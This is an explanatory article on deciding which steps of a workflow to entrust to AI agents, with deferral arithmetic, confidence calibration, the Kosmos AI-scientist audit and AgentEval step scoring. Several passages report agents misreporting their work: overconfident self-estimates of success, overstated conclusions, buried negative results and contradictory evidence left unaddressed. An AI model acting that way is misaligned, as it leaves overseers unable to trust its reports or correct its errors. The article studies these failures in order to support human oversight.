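# Trusting AI agents that are reliable at some steps of a decision and unreliable at others

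## Why one reliability figure misleads when a decision has several steps

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools and acting on the results. Businesses, hospitals and laboratories use agents for work that ends in a decision, such as whether to refund a customer or what price to quote for an order. A workflow is the ordered steps that lead to one such decision, and a run is one complete attempt at it. A step is a part of the workflow whose result someone can judge right or wrong on its own.

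An agent may be excellent at one step of a decision and poor at the next. Whoever deploys it has to set its scope of autonomy, meaning the steps it may complete without a person's approval and the conditions for doing so. Outside that scope, the agent defers, which means it hands a step or a finished case to a person to settle. Too much deferral wastes people's time on work the agent does well, while too little lets its errors through. The goal is calibrated trust, which means relying on the agent at each step to the degree that it is actually reliable there.

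A single success rate for the whole agent is a poor basis for deciding which steps to trust it with. Even an accurate rate can lead to the wrong division of work between people and the agent.

### A refund in five steps

Suppose a customer asks a shop to take back a pair of headphones. The agent finds the order record, reads the refund policy, calculates the amount owed, judges whether the customer deserves an exception, and issues the payment. The exception is hard to judge if, say, the return period ended two days ago and the customer spent its last week in hospital, which the policy does not mention.

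Say the agent gets the exception right 70% of the time and each of the other four steps right 99% of the time. The average over the five steps is 93%, which sounds like a dependable agent. But the refund comes out right only if all five steps do. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of that is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.70, or about 67%, so one refund in three goes wrong. (Independence is a simplification: an agent that pulls up the wrong record will probably get the amount wrong too.)

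The shop could spend money on the four good steps or give the exception to an employee who judges such cases correctly 98% of the time.

| | Agent does everything | Four good steps improved | Person judges the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four routine steps | 99% | 99.9% | 99% |
| Judging the exception | 70% | 70% | 98% |
| Average over the five steps | 93% | 94% | 99% |
| Whole run succeeds | 67% | 70% | 94% |

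Cutting errors in the routine steps by 90% raises the run's success rate by less than three percentage points. Even if all four routine steps were perfect, the run would succeed only 70% of the time, because it can't succeed more often than the exception step does. Handing over that one step adds 27 points.

The success rate of the whole run does at least measure how often customers get the right refund, but it doesn't show which steps to hand over, and two agents with the same rate can need quite different supervision. Five steps that are each 92.4% reliable also produce a run that succeeds 67% of the time. In that workflow, having an employee who is right 98% of the time take over any one step would raise the run's success rate only to about 71%.

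### Why intuition about difficulty is a poor substitute

Measuring every step takes effort, but a manager can't reliably guess that the agent will fail where a person would struggle, because language models have a record of not following that pattern. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual name for this mismatch, the "jagged frontier", in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a working paper about an experiment on management consultants. The journal version places tasks from the same workflow on both sides of the frontier, even when they look about equally hard to the people doing them.

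In *Centaurs and Cyborgs*, a post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick compares the limit of AI's abilities to a fortress wall that juts out in some places and folds back in others. The AI can do the tasks inside the wall, but the wall is invisible. Writing a sonnet and writing a poem of exactly 50 words seem equally difficult, yet the AI of 2023 could manage only the sonnet, because it processed text in tokens (chunks that need not match whole words).

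In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) trace the idea of jaggedness, or uneven ability, to Moravec's paradox of 1988, which holds that high-level reasoning takes little computation compared with low-level perception. They define jaggedness relative to people, so a model that beats people by the same margin at everything counts as smooth. In their worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, an earlier Google model, scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in competition mathematics and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles. Averaging the two scores puts the model about half a standard deviation above the human average, which understates its skill at mathematics and overstates its skill at visual puzzles.

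Newer models can do more than older ones, but their abilities are still uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark from November, tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each family testing the same skill with small changes of wording or image, and every model answered every question six times. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it tried each question in a family four times. For the same five models, the result was between 80% and 92%.

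Each of the five models could get at least some answers right in every family, so outright inability was rarely the cause. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. A refund agent that reads photographed receipts relies on the same kind of perception, although it may have software that helps, whereas the benchmark tested models without tools.

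These percentages are not everyday error rates, because the benchmark's developers kept only questions that at least one model in a panel of earlier models got wrong. Still, 16 of the 18 models came out after the questions were written, so the developers did not choose the questions to defeat those models in particular.

Kelly and colleagues also compared models with people. Four people, using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, attempted each of 315 candidate questions. They did best on vision questions (84%) and worst on mathematical and algorithmic ones (76%). The models showed the reverse order, with 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions and 83% on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, on a scale where 1 means the same ordering and −1 the opposite. The question set was assembled from models' blind spots, so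 it probably exaggerates the difference, and the result is not a good reason to expect that questions harder for people are generally easier for models.

Other comparisons find partial agreement between human and model performance. *HUME* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 across 19 combinations of task and language, all for models that turn text into numerical representations. *The Shared Word* (2026) reports that models generally did better on the Dutch word puzzles that more people solved. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items on which all three human judgments were wrong. Conversely, *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) lists words such as "data" and "papa", which people find easily in spelling puzzles but models missed more than 92% of the time.

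Disagreement among human experts is no safer a guide to which steps an AI will get wrong. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of language models that grade short written answers, found no reliable link between how well human graders agreed on an item and how well the models did on it. Human difficulty carries some information about AI difficulty, but a correlation of 0.52 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in rank order, so a step that looks trivial could still be the 70% step.

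### When to defer a single step

Suppose the deployer has measured the probability p that the agent will get a given step right. Whether to hand that step to a person also depends on the loss L that an error would cause, the probability h that the person would get it right, and the burden c of having the person handle it, which includes their time and any harm from the delay.

If the agent acts, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If the person acts, the shop pays c for certain and still faces an expected loss of (1 − h)L, because people make mistakes as well. The agent should act when its side is no more expensive:

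(1 − p)L ≤ c + (1 − h)L

Dividing by L and rearranging gives

p ≥ h − c/L

If an employee is right 97% of the time and costs $20 per case, the accuracy the agent needs to decide a case itself depends on the cost of a wrong refund. If a wrong refund costs $1,000, the threshold is 0.97 − 0.02 = 0.95. If it costs $100, the threshold drops to 0.97 − 0.20 = 0.77. The agent's 70% accuracy at judging exceptions is below both. When a wrong refund costs $100, letting the agent judge an exception costs $30 on average, and deferring to the employee costs $23. When it costs $1,000, the averages are $300 and $50. When it costs less than about $74, the employee's time costs more than the errors it would prevent, and the agent should judge even the exceptions.

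Using the agent's 93% average in the rule, instead of its reliability at each step, assigns some steps wrongly. At a stake of $1,000, the average is below the threshold of 0.95, so all five steps go to the employee. Four of them are needless work for the employee, because the agent would have cost $10 in expected errors on each, compared with $50 for the employee. At a stake of $100, the average is above the threshold of 0.77, so the agent keeps all five steps and makes avoidable errors on the exception, which it should have handed over.

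The rule derives from work on pattern recognition, where *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the optimal rule for rejecting an input instead of classifying it. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* attributes to Chow a form of this rule in which a classifier should abstain when its expected loss exceeds a fixed penalty for abstaining. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) notes that this is the special case in which whoever receives the rejected input is always right. In the refund example, that means setting h = 1, which raises the thresholds from 0.95 to 0.98 and from 0.77 to 0.80, so a shop that assumes its employees never err will send them too many cases.

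The size of that mistake depends on how accurate the people are. In Humanity's First Exam, a single person answered 90.8% of the retained original questions correctly, even after Kelly and colleagues had dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people solved. The best models scored higher than that on the full set. If p is greater than h, the rule never favours deferral, however high the stakes. Silly-looking failures by the agent don't necessarily mean that a person would do better.

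The expert's chance of being right, h, also changes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) treats it as varying with the case and over time. With no handling cost, the paper's optimal policy is to defer exactly when the expert is currently at least as likely to be right as the model. When handling does have a cost, changes in h still matter. If an employee's accuracy slips from 97% to 90% late in a long shift, the threshold for a $1,000 error falls from 0.95 to 0.88, and some cases that deserved a human decision in the morning no longer do.

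### Where the probability comes from

The discussion so far takes p as known, but the rule needs a trustworthy p for this step in this case, and an average for the step can be too coarse. Suppose half of the exception requests are clear and half are murky, and the agent is right on 95% of the clear ones and 45% of the murky ones. Its average is still 70%. If the stake is $100 and the employee is equally good at both kinds, the shop should let the agent settle the clear requests, at an expected cost of $5 each, and pay $23 each for the employee to handle the murky ones. The mean cost is then $14 per request, compared with $23 if the shop defers every request and $30 if it defers none. Coverage, the share of cases the agent settles without human review, is 50% for this step.

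To get that saving, the shop needs a way to tell clear requests from unclear ones, and the obvious candidate is the agent's own confidence. A useful confidence score has two properties that are easy to confuse, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the success rate, so 80% of the cases given 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks successes above failures. Researchers usually measure it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

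Calibration and the ability to rank cases by their chance of success are separate properties of a confidence score. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a constant prediction equal to the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but carries no information about which cases will fail. If an agent succeeds on 70% of exceptions and reports 70% on every one, its confidence is correct on average, but the rule can only defer all the exceptions or none. An agent that reports 99% on clear requests and 90% on murky ones ranks them perfectly but is poorly calibrated. Both numbers clear the 0.77 threshold, so the rule doesn't defer the murky requests.

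Measurements on real agents show both faults. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three coding models attempt 100 software tasks, then asked a second copy of each model to inspect the finished code and estimate the chance that it worked. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 77%, but the true success rate was 22%. A stated 77% would just clear the refund shop's threshold for a $100 error, because it implies an expected loss of $23, the same as the employee's. With a true success rate of 22%, the expected loss would be $78.

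This overconfidence is fairly easy to correct if the deployer has records of past outcomes. For GPT-5.2-Codex, Kaddour and colleagues fitted a curve that converts stated confidence into observed success rates, and the average gap between the two shrank from 0.42 to 0.01. But the curve doesn't change how the score ranks cases, and the AUROC in this condition was only 0.58, with a margin of error that included chance. The corrected score would be about right on average, but the shop would still have almost no basis for choosing which cases to review. Newer models have since replaced all three, and 100 tasks is a small sample, so the exact numbers matter less than the finding that correcting calibration did not make the score better at separating successes from failures.

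An agent's confidence scores are sometimes better for ranking cases than as probabilities. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of prompting agents for their confidence and found all three overconfident, but judged the scores useful for ranking cases if they are not read as probabilities. Whether the rankings or the probabilities are unreliable seems to depend on the agent and the task, so a deployer has to test both on its own cases. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities it uses contain errors.

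An agent's confidence that a whole run will succeed is also a poor guide to who should take the next step. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains agents to estimate whether the current run will reach its goal, and reports that the training turns a weak agent's confidence into a reliable early signal of the outcome. An operator could use that signal to stop a run early if it is likely to fail, but should not use it to assign individual steps. In the refund workflow, a perfectly calibrated estimate for the whole run would start at 67%, below both thresholds. A shop that applied that estimate to every step would have an employee look up order records, which the agent finds correctly 99 times in 100.

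## Kosmos: an AI scientist whose accuracy depends on the kind of claim

Reliability can vary between statements in a single document as well as between steps of a task. Edison Scientific released Kosmos, an "AI scientist", in November 2025. Kosmos is an agent that takes a dataset and a research question, investigates, and writes up its findings. Its developers had experts check a sample of its statements and reported accuracy separately for data analysis, literature review and interpretation.

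### How Kosmos works

A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and an open-ended objective, such as explaining why cooling protects the brains of mice from injury (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025). Kosmos then works in cycles for up to 12 hours. In each cycle, it launches up to ten tasks for agents that either write and run analysis code or search and read scientific papers. It adds summaries of the results to a shared record, which the developers call a world model, and uses that record to choose the next cycle's tasks. The record keeps about 200 separate agent sessions working on the same question. In an average run, Kosmos executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers.

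At the end, Kosmos writes up three or four discoveries, each with about 25 claims. Every statement cites either a paper or the notebook of code that produced the result. The scientist can't step in between cycles, so Kosmos runs the whole investigation autonomously, and the first thing a person can check is the finished report.

### The audit of 102 statements

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. Experts marked each statement as supported or refuted, without seeing the code or papers behind it. They checked data-analysis statements by running their own analyses of the same dataset, and literature statements by searching the literature themselves. For interpretations, they judged only whether each was a reasonable inference from the report, and were instructed to assume that the results it rested on were correct.

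| Kind of statement | Supported | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature review | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

The counts are inferred from the published percentages, since 55, 28 and 19 are the only group sizes that fit all three and add up to 102. With only 19 interpretations, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. The gap between interpretations and the other statements is still probably real. Experts supported 84% of the other statements, and if interpretations were equally reliable, a gap at least this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test). But that calculation treats the statements as independent, and statements from the same report share data and arguments, so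 the evidence is somewhat weaker than the 2% figure suggests.

The three percentages also measure different things. The experts took the underlying results as given, so 57.9% is the chance that an interpretation follows from those results, whether or not the results are correct. If an interpretation rests on one data-analysis statement, and the two fail independently, the chance that both hold up is 0.855 × 0.579, or about 50%. A "refuted" interpretation could still be true, since the expert may only have found the evidence too weak to support it.

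### Why weak interpretation is costly

One of the refuted interpretations came from the study of cooled mice. Kosmos reported that polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of a class of membrane lipids in the cooled mice and 30.0% in mice that had the same treatment but stayed warm. It concluded that the cooled mice were remodelling their membranes, which could help preserve membrane function. The expert wasn't persuaded that a difference of one percentage point mattered biologically, since it might be too small to protect a membrane. The control group also fell between the other two, which counted against that interpretation.

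The numbers in this example could all be correct. Rodriques and Hinks (2025) emphasise in *Kosmos*, the company's launch announcement, that a reader can trace every conclusion to specific lines of code or passages in papers. That makes the 31.0% much easier to check. But finding working code and a correct figure would bring the reader no closer to knowing whether the membranes had adapted.

This matters because readers mostly act on the interpretation. A laboratory is unlikely to fund an experiment because a lipid proportion rose by one point, but it might do so because the lipids seem to protect the brain. If that inference is unsupported, the laboratory can waste its money even though the analysis was sound.

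Mitchener and colleagues think the low score probably comes from Kosmos's tendency to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Their evaluators also found that it made claims that were too strong. Rodriques and Hinks add that Kosmos is more likely to pursue spurious correlations in longer runs.

Restricting an agent to description would avoid many of these errors, but it would also remove much of the reason for using one. In *StatefulDiscovery*, Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) had a language model rate agents' claims from 1 to 5 on how well the evidence supported them and how much they added to a basic first analysis. Claims from a plain coding agent averaged 4.27 for support but only 2.51 for how much they added.

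### An independent audit in radiation biology

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tested four claims that Kosmos had produced from public radiation datasets. They compared each claim with a null model, which shows what results to expect by chance. For claims that a gene or group of genes predicted some outcome, they checked how often randomly chosen genes predicted it equally well.

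The first claim was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes before irradiation would respond more strongly through p53, a protein that switches on protective genes when DNA is damaged. Across four cell lines, the correlation was −0.40, so lines with more active repair genes responded slightly less, if anything. Of 10,000 random sets of five genes, 75.6% gave a correlation at least that strong in either direction. Nusrat and Nusrat call the claim refuted, but "unsupported" may be more accurate. With four cell lines, even a perfect correlation would arise by chance one time in twelve, so this dataset could not have settled the question.

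Two more claims concerned 16 breast cancer cell lines. Kosmos proposed that the activity of a gene called OGT predicted how strongly radiation would suppress one group of genes. The correlation was 0.23, which 34.1% of random genes matched or beat. Kosmos also proposed that another gene, CDO1, predicted how strongly radiation would activate a different group. That correlation was 0.70, which only 0.39% of random genes matched or beat. Nusrat and Nusrat count CDO1 as a well-supported discovery. But 0.39% of 10,000 genes is 39 genes, so the result would be less impressive if Kosmos had found CDO1 by searching the whole dataset for a strong correlation.

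The last claim was that a score based on the activity of 12 genes could predict which prostate cancer patients would relapse after treatment. In data from 248 patients, the score ranked pairs of patients correctly 61.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only 1.7% of random 12-gene scores were at least as accurate. But when Nusrat and Nusrat measured how much the risk of relapse rose with the score, 37% of random scores showed an effect at least as large. They classed the claim as ambiguous.

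Four claims are too few to estimate an accuracy rate, and the tests reused the data that Kosmos had analysed, so even the CDO1 finding needs testing on new data. But the audit shows how much work reviewing an interpretation can take. The weakness of the OGT claim became clear only after a new analysis with random genes. The experts in the Kosmos audit only had to judge whether a claim followed from the report, and a reviewer who did the same with the OGT claim might have accepted it.

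### Does the pattern recur in replication studies?

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) scores agents separately on each stage of a replication, which tests a published claim on new data. It uses 39 studies in the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already tried to replicate, 20 of them successfully. The agent extracts the details of the original study and searches the web for suitable new data. It then plans and runs the analysis, interprets the output, and judges whether the claim replicated. The benchmark supplies the right data for the analysis, so a failed search doesn't affect the later stages.

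| | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting study details (0–100) | 58 | 63 | 61 | 64 |
| Found all the data needed | 11% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Running the analysis (0–100) | 80 | 69 | 95 | 95 |
| Interpretation, GPT-4o as judge (0–100) | 82 | 87 | 95 | 91 |
| Interpretation, GPT-5 as judge (0–100) | 53 | 74 | 72 | 77 |
| Correct final verdict | 62% | 49% | 67% | 77% |

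Finding data was by far the weakest stage. The best agents found everything they needed for only 3 of the 19 studies in that test. Kosmos's audit did not test this stage, because its users supply the data. The extraction scores look low too, but human annotators scored only 71 on the same task.

The interpretation scores depend heavily on which language model grades them. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the judge, the scores fell by 13 to 29 points. GPT-4o's grades correlated better with those of human evaluators (0.66, against 0.53 for GPT-5), but the humans agreed only moderately with each other. The final verdicts are a more reliable measure because they need no judge. GPT-5 got 30 of 39 right, while always answering "replicated" would have got 20 right.

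So agents that scored 95 for running the analysis still reached the wrong verdict in a quarter to a third of studies. Not all of those errors were failures of interpretation. In one case, an agent translating code into another language loaded the wrong data file, which had a similar name to the right one. The conclusion was wrong, but the code ran cleanly, so someone who checked only whether it had finished would have missed the mistake.

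Interpretation was also a narrower task in ReplicatorBench than in Kosmos. The agent had to apply a rule fixed in advance, checking whether a result was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. Kosmos has to propose mechanisms, and it has no such rule for judging when a proposal goes too far. High interpretation scores in ReplicatorBench are therefore compatible with 57.9% accuracy on interpretation in the Kosmos audit. Both evaluations found large differences within a single workflow, but the weakest part differed.

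### Evaluations of newer AI scientists

An audit of four other AI scientists found a different order again. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, checked whether ideas matched the sources cited for them, whether the code matched the method described, and whether the experiments supported the conclusions. In the three systems that Wang and colleagues had not built, links from experiment to conclusion were the soundest, with 34% faulty or impossible to verify, compared with 68% of links from source to idea and 77% of links from method to code. But only 14 of the 186 problem links were confirmed mismatches. The systems had kept too few records to check the rest, so the percentages mostly measure record-keeping.

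Other evaluations suggest that agents often handle inconvenient evidence badly. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent identifying a molecule from its spectrum. The agent proposed a structure that implied a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal came from three. It noted the discrepancy and still gave that structure as its final answer. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) diagnosed agents' failures on 100 research tasks and found the same behaviour more widely. Agents judged a problem correctly and then did nothing about it. The paper reports rates of 78.1% for buried negative results and 60.8% for contradictory evidence left unaddressed.

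A correct answer doesn't guarantee good reasoning either. In *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), which tests agents on synthetic medical data, three attempts identified exactly the right causes of a disease, but the quality of their reasoning varied widely.

The 85.5% accuracy for data analysis may not hold for harder data. Kosmos handles datasets of up to about 5 gigabytes and works best when they are clean and well labelled. *BixBench3* (Koch, 2026) tested 13 models on processing raw biological data through to scientific results. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.48 out of 1. Average scores were 0.36 on tasks with less than 100 gigabytes of data and 0.10 on larger ones. They also fell from 0.36 for analyses with one or two sequential steps to 0.24 for those with three or more. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology*, agents had to recover a scientific conclusion from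 raw or nearly raw data without being told which methods to use, and the strongest systems succeeded in 16 of 63 runs.

Results for another AI scientist are more encouraging. In *OpenScientist*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) had experts evaluate it in four medical case studies. One included a randomised control, a dataset with no real signal, and the system distinguished it from the real data. But the evaluation doesn't report accuracy by kind of claim. None of these studies repeats the Kosmos audit on a newer system, so it is still unknown whether the gap in accuracy between analysis and interpretation has narrowed.

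### Which statements to check

The rule for deferring a step can also be applied to each kind of statement. Suppose a reviewer judges statements correctly 90% of the time, each review costs $100, and acting on a wrong statement costs $1,000. Accepting a statement without review is then worthwhile if its chance of being correct is above 80% (0.90 − 100/1,000). Kosmos's data analysis statements (85.5% accurate) and literature review statements (82.1%) are above this threshold, and its interpretation statements (57.9%) are well below it.

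The small sample matters less for interpretations than for the other two kinds of statement. Even the top of the interval for interpretations, 77%, is below the threshold, so on these assumptions a person should review every one. The case for accepting the other two kinds is weaker, because their intervals extend down to 74% and 64%. A laboratory that spot-checks statements and tallies the results will soon have a better estimate than the published one. If 85.5% of data-analysis statements are right, a check of ten will find at least one error about 79% of the time.

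Spot checks estimate an error rate, but they miss most individual errors. In the Kosmos sample, reviewing every interpretation would have meant reading 19% of the statements and exposed at most 8 of the 21 unsupported ones, because the other 13 were about data or literature. If a wrong statement costs $10,000 instead of $1,000, the threshold rises to 0.89 and none of the three kinds of statement meets it. A laboratory planning an expensive experiment around the mouse lipids should therefore both recompute the 31.0% and ask whether one percentage point could protect a membrane.

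## Scoring each step and combining the scores

Experts checked the 102 Kosmos statements by hand. A shop whose agent handles thousands of refunds can't do that for every step, so it needs an automatic way to score steps. It also needs a way to combine the scores, because the customer only cares whether the refund is right. A low score at one step may result from an earlier mistake, and combining accurate confidence scores from every step can still give the wrong confidence for the whole run.

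### Tracing a failure to its origin

*AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that scores the steps of a finished run. The system first rebuilds the run as a graph, with an arrow from each step to the steps that use its output. Every step has one of five types: planning, choosing a tool, setting the tool's parameters, executing the call, or synthesis (writing up the results). A language model scores each step from 1 to 5, using a rubric for that type. For choosing a tool, 5 means the agent picked the best one available, and 1 means the tool it picked could not do the job.

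The judge scores the plan against the user's request, and each later step against the material it received from earlier steps. A score below 3 counts as a failure, or below 2.5 for parameters. AgentEval then checks the steps that fed directly into the failed one. If none of them failed, the failed step is a root cause. Otherwise, AgentEval labels the failure as propagated from whichever of those steps scored lowest.

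In one example, a customer-service agent chose the wrong tool at the second of five steps, and the judge scored that choice 1.2. In the refund workflow, this could mean searching the delivery records instead of the orders. The next three steps scored 2.1, 1.8 and 2.3, so they failed too. AgentEval traces the failure back one step at a time from the fifth step to the second, and stops there because the first step, the plan, was sound.

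Guo and colleagues then corrected the tool choice and had the later steps scored again. The scores rose to 4.6, 4.3 and 4.1. A manager who saw only the original scores might have assigned an employee to four steps, when only the second needed one.

Across 450 test cases, 535 of the 847 failed steps (63%) had inherited their failure. When Guo and colleagues corrected the supposed root cause in 30 failing runs, the later scores improved in 26. The same kind of AI judge produced both sets of scores, so this partly tests whether the judge is consistent with itself. During a four-month pilot, engineers used the method to trace 23% of the customer-service agent's failures to a bug that cut off text in the step that retrieved company policy. Fixing it lowered the agent's failure rate by eight percentage points.

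### How often AgentEval is right

Guo and colleagues compared AgentEval with domain experts on 150 runs containing 987 steps, of which the experts considered 195 to be failures.

| Method | Failed steps found | False alarm rate | Root causes identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge scores only the final output | 41% | 8% | not applicable |
| 47 hand-written rules | 58% | 5% | 45% |
| AI judge scores each step, without the graph | 67% | 15% | 38% |
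| AgentEval | 89% | 7% | 72% |

A judge that scores only the final output cannot directly flag an earlier step, so its 41% is a poor measure of how well it judges. The judge that scores each step without the graph is a fairer comparison because it uses the same model and rubrics as the judge with the graph. Adding the graph nearly doubled the share of root causes identified correctly. The graph helped more in longer workflows: the share of failures found rose 15 points in runs of up to three steps and 28 points in runs of six or more.

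Pairs of experts agreed on the root cause 81% of the time, so AgentEval's 72% is not far below what people manage. Most of its wrong attributions (also 72%) pointed to a step one link away from the right one. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) also suggests that people find this kind of diagnosis hard. In that study, people independently decided which stage of a workflow each failure belonged to. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.69 for 150 failures reported on GitHub and 0.61 for 80 failures described in research papers.

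AgentEval performed worse on workflows from outside its developers' organisation. On two public benchmarks, for customer service and software repair, it still found at least 78% of failed steps but correctly identified only 52% to 61% of root causes. A shop that adopts the system for a new workflow can probably expect results closer to these.

The published figures on agreement with people are not entirely consistent. Guo and colleagues report a kappa of 0.84 between AgentEval and the experts, but in their tally of individual scores, the two gave the same score on 826 of the 987 steps, which gives a kappa of 0.78 under the standard formula. The false alarm figures are harder to reconcile. If AgentEval wrongly flagged 7% of the 792 steps that experts did not consider failures, it raised about 55 false alarms, and roughly one flag in four was wrong. The tally shows only 13 false alarms, or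 about one flag in fifteen. An employee who reviews flagged steps would notice that difference, so a deployer should count false alarms on its own runs.

### What an AI judge can miss

The judge works only from the record of the run. Guo and colleagues examined 156 steps where the judge disagreed with the experts, and in 31% of them the experts had used knowledge that wasn't in the record. Judging an exception to the refund policy could easily depend on such knowledge. For example, an employee may know that the shop always makes allowances for customers who were in hospital, even though nobody wrote that down.

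Guo and colleagues argue that a judge does not need to be able to do the agent's task, because checking a step is generally easier than performing it. This is convincing for parameters, which the judge can compare with a specification, but less so for interpretation, where exposing a weak claim can take a new analysis, as it did in the radiation-biology audit of Kosmos. Consistent with this, AgentEval agreed with people most on whether the agent had selected the right tool (0.92) and least on whether the final synthesis was complete (0.76).

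The results also depend on the judge, which was GPT-4o in the main results. Switching to Llama 3 70B lowered the share of failed steps found from 89% to 80% and the share of correct root causes from 72% to 61%.

All the models in the study date from 2024, and the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Current agents presumably choose the wrong tool less often. If their remaining mistakes are mostly subtle errors of interpretation, a judge may catch a smaller share of them, although a newer judge would also be more capable. The study can't show which effect is larger.

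### Turning step scores into a run score

AgentEval combines the scores of a run's steps into a weighted harmonic mean, a kind of average that low scores pull down strongly. If step i has score qᵢ and weight wᵢ, the run's score is

Q = Σwᵢ / Σ(wᵢ/qᵢ)

A step's weight is one plus the number of later steps that depend on it. In a chain of five steps, the weights are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so early failures count for more. That makes sense for debugging, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

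It makes less sense for deciding whether the run succeeded. Suppose four steps score 5 and one scores 1. The run scores 2.4 if the second step fails and 3.9 if the last step fails. The last step in the refund workflow is the payment, so a run in which the agent calculates the right amount but pays the wrong customer would score 3.9 out of 5.

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) uses a simpler weighted sum. It divides each task into three to six subtasks, with weights that add up to 1, and the agent's score is the total weight of the subtasks it completes. One task is to repair a program that queries its database once for every order instead of fetching the orders together. Identifying the cause is worth 0.25, reducing the number of queries 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20, and passing the supplied tests 0.20.

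Programs do most of the scoring by checking the files the agent leaves behind, which avoids many of the problems with an AI judge. But the weights are still a matter of judgment. An agent that does everything except keep the data intact scores 0.80, even though the database's owner might prefer that it had done nothing.

Khanal and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks. On tasks that take a person up to five minutes, the models earned 81% of the available credit on average and fully completed the task in 76% of attempts. On tasks that take 30 minutes to two hours, they earned 61% and completed 51%. Failed attempts earned about a fifth of the credit on average at both lengths, so the gap between credit and completion grew from five points to ten only because about twice as many attempts failed on the longer tasks.

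Partly finished work is useful if someone can continue it. A programmer can take over a half-finished repair, so partial credit helps show how much work remains. But if an agent reads the refund policy correctly and then pays the wrong customer, the correct reading doesn't help the customer who was owed the refund.

In software engineering, partial credit fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A limit on how long an agent may work alone would therefore need to differ between the two kinds of work.

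The rule for deferring a case compares the agent's chance of success with a person's. Neither kind of run score is a probability, so a score of 3.9 out of 5 or 0.80 out of 1 can't be used as the agent's chance of success.

### Accurate confidence in every step, wrong confidence in the run

Multiplying the probabilities for each step gives the correct probability for the run if the steps succeed or fail independently. Lin and colleagues show that if they don't, the result can be badly wrong even when the agent's confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated.

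Their example has two steps whose success depends on the same toss of a fair coin. Suppose both succeed on heads and fail on tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so an agent that reports 50% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two confidences gives a 25% chance that the whole run succeeds, but the actual chance is 50% because the steps always succeed or fail together.

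Now suppose the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails. Each still succeeds half the time and the product is 25%, but the run never succeeds. The agent reports the same confidence in both versions, so any formula that uses only those reports gives the same result for a run that works half the time and one that never works.

The missing information is how strongly the steps depend on each other. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates of two steps and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

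p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

If one step succeeds 95% of the time, the next succeeds 70% of the time, and the two are independent, both succeed 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5% of the time. If their successes have a correlation of 0.3 instead, the correlation adds 0.3 × 0.218 × 0.458 = 0.030, which raises the chance that both succeed to 69.5%.

The correction is small because the share of runs in which both steps succeed must be between 65% and 70%. It can't exceed the weaker step's success rate of 70%, and it can't fall below 65% because the first step fails in 5% of runs and the second in 30%, so at most 35% of runs include a failure. For the five-step refund, multiplying the success rates gave 67%, and the same reasoning puts the true figure between 66% and 70%, however the steps depend on each other.

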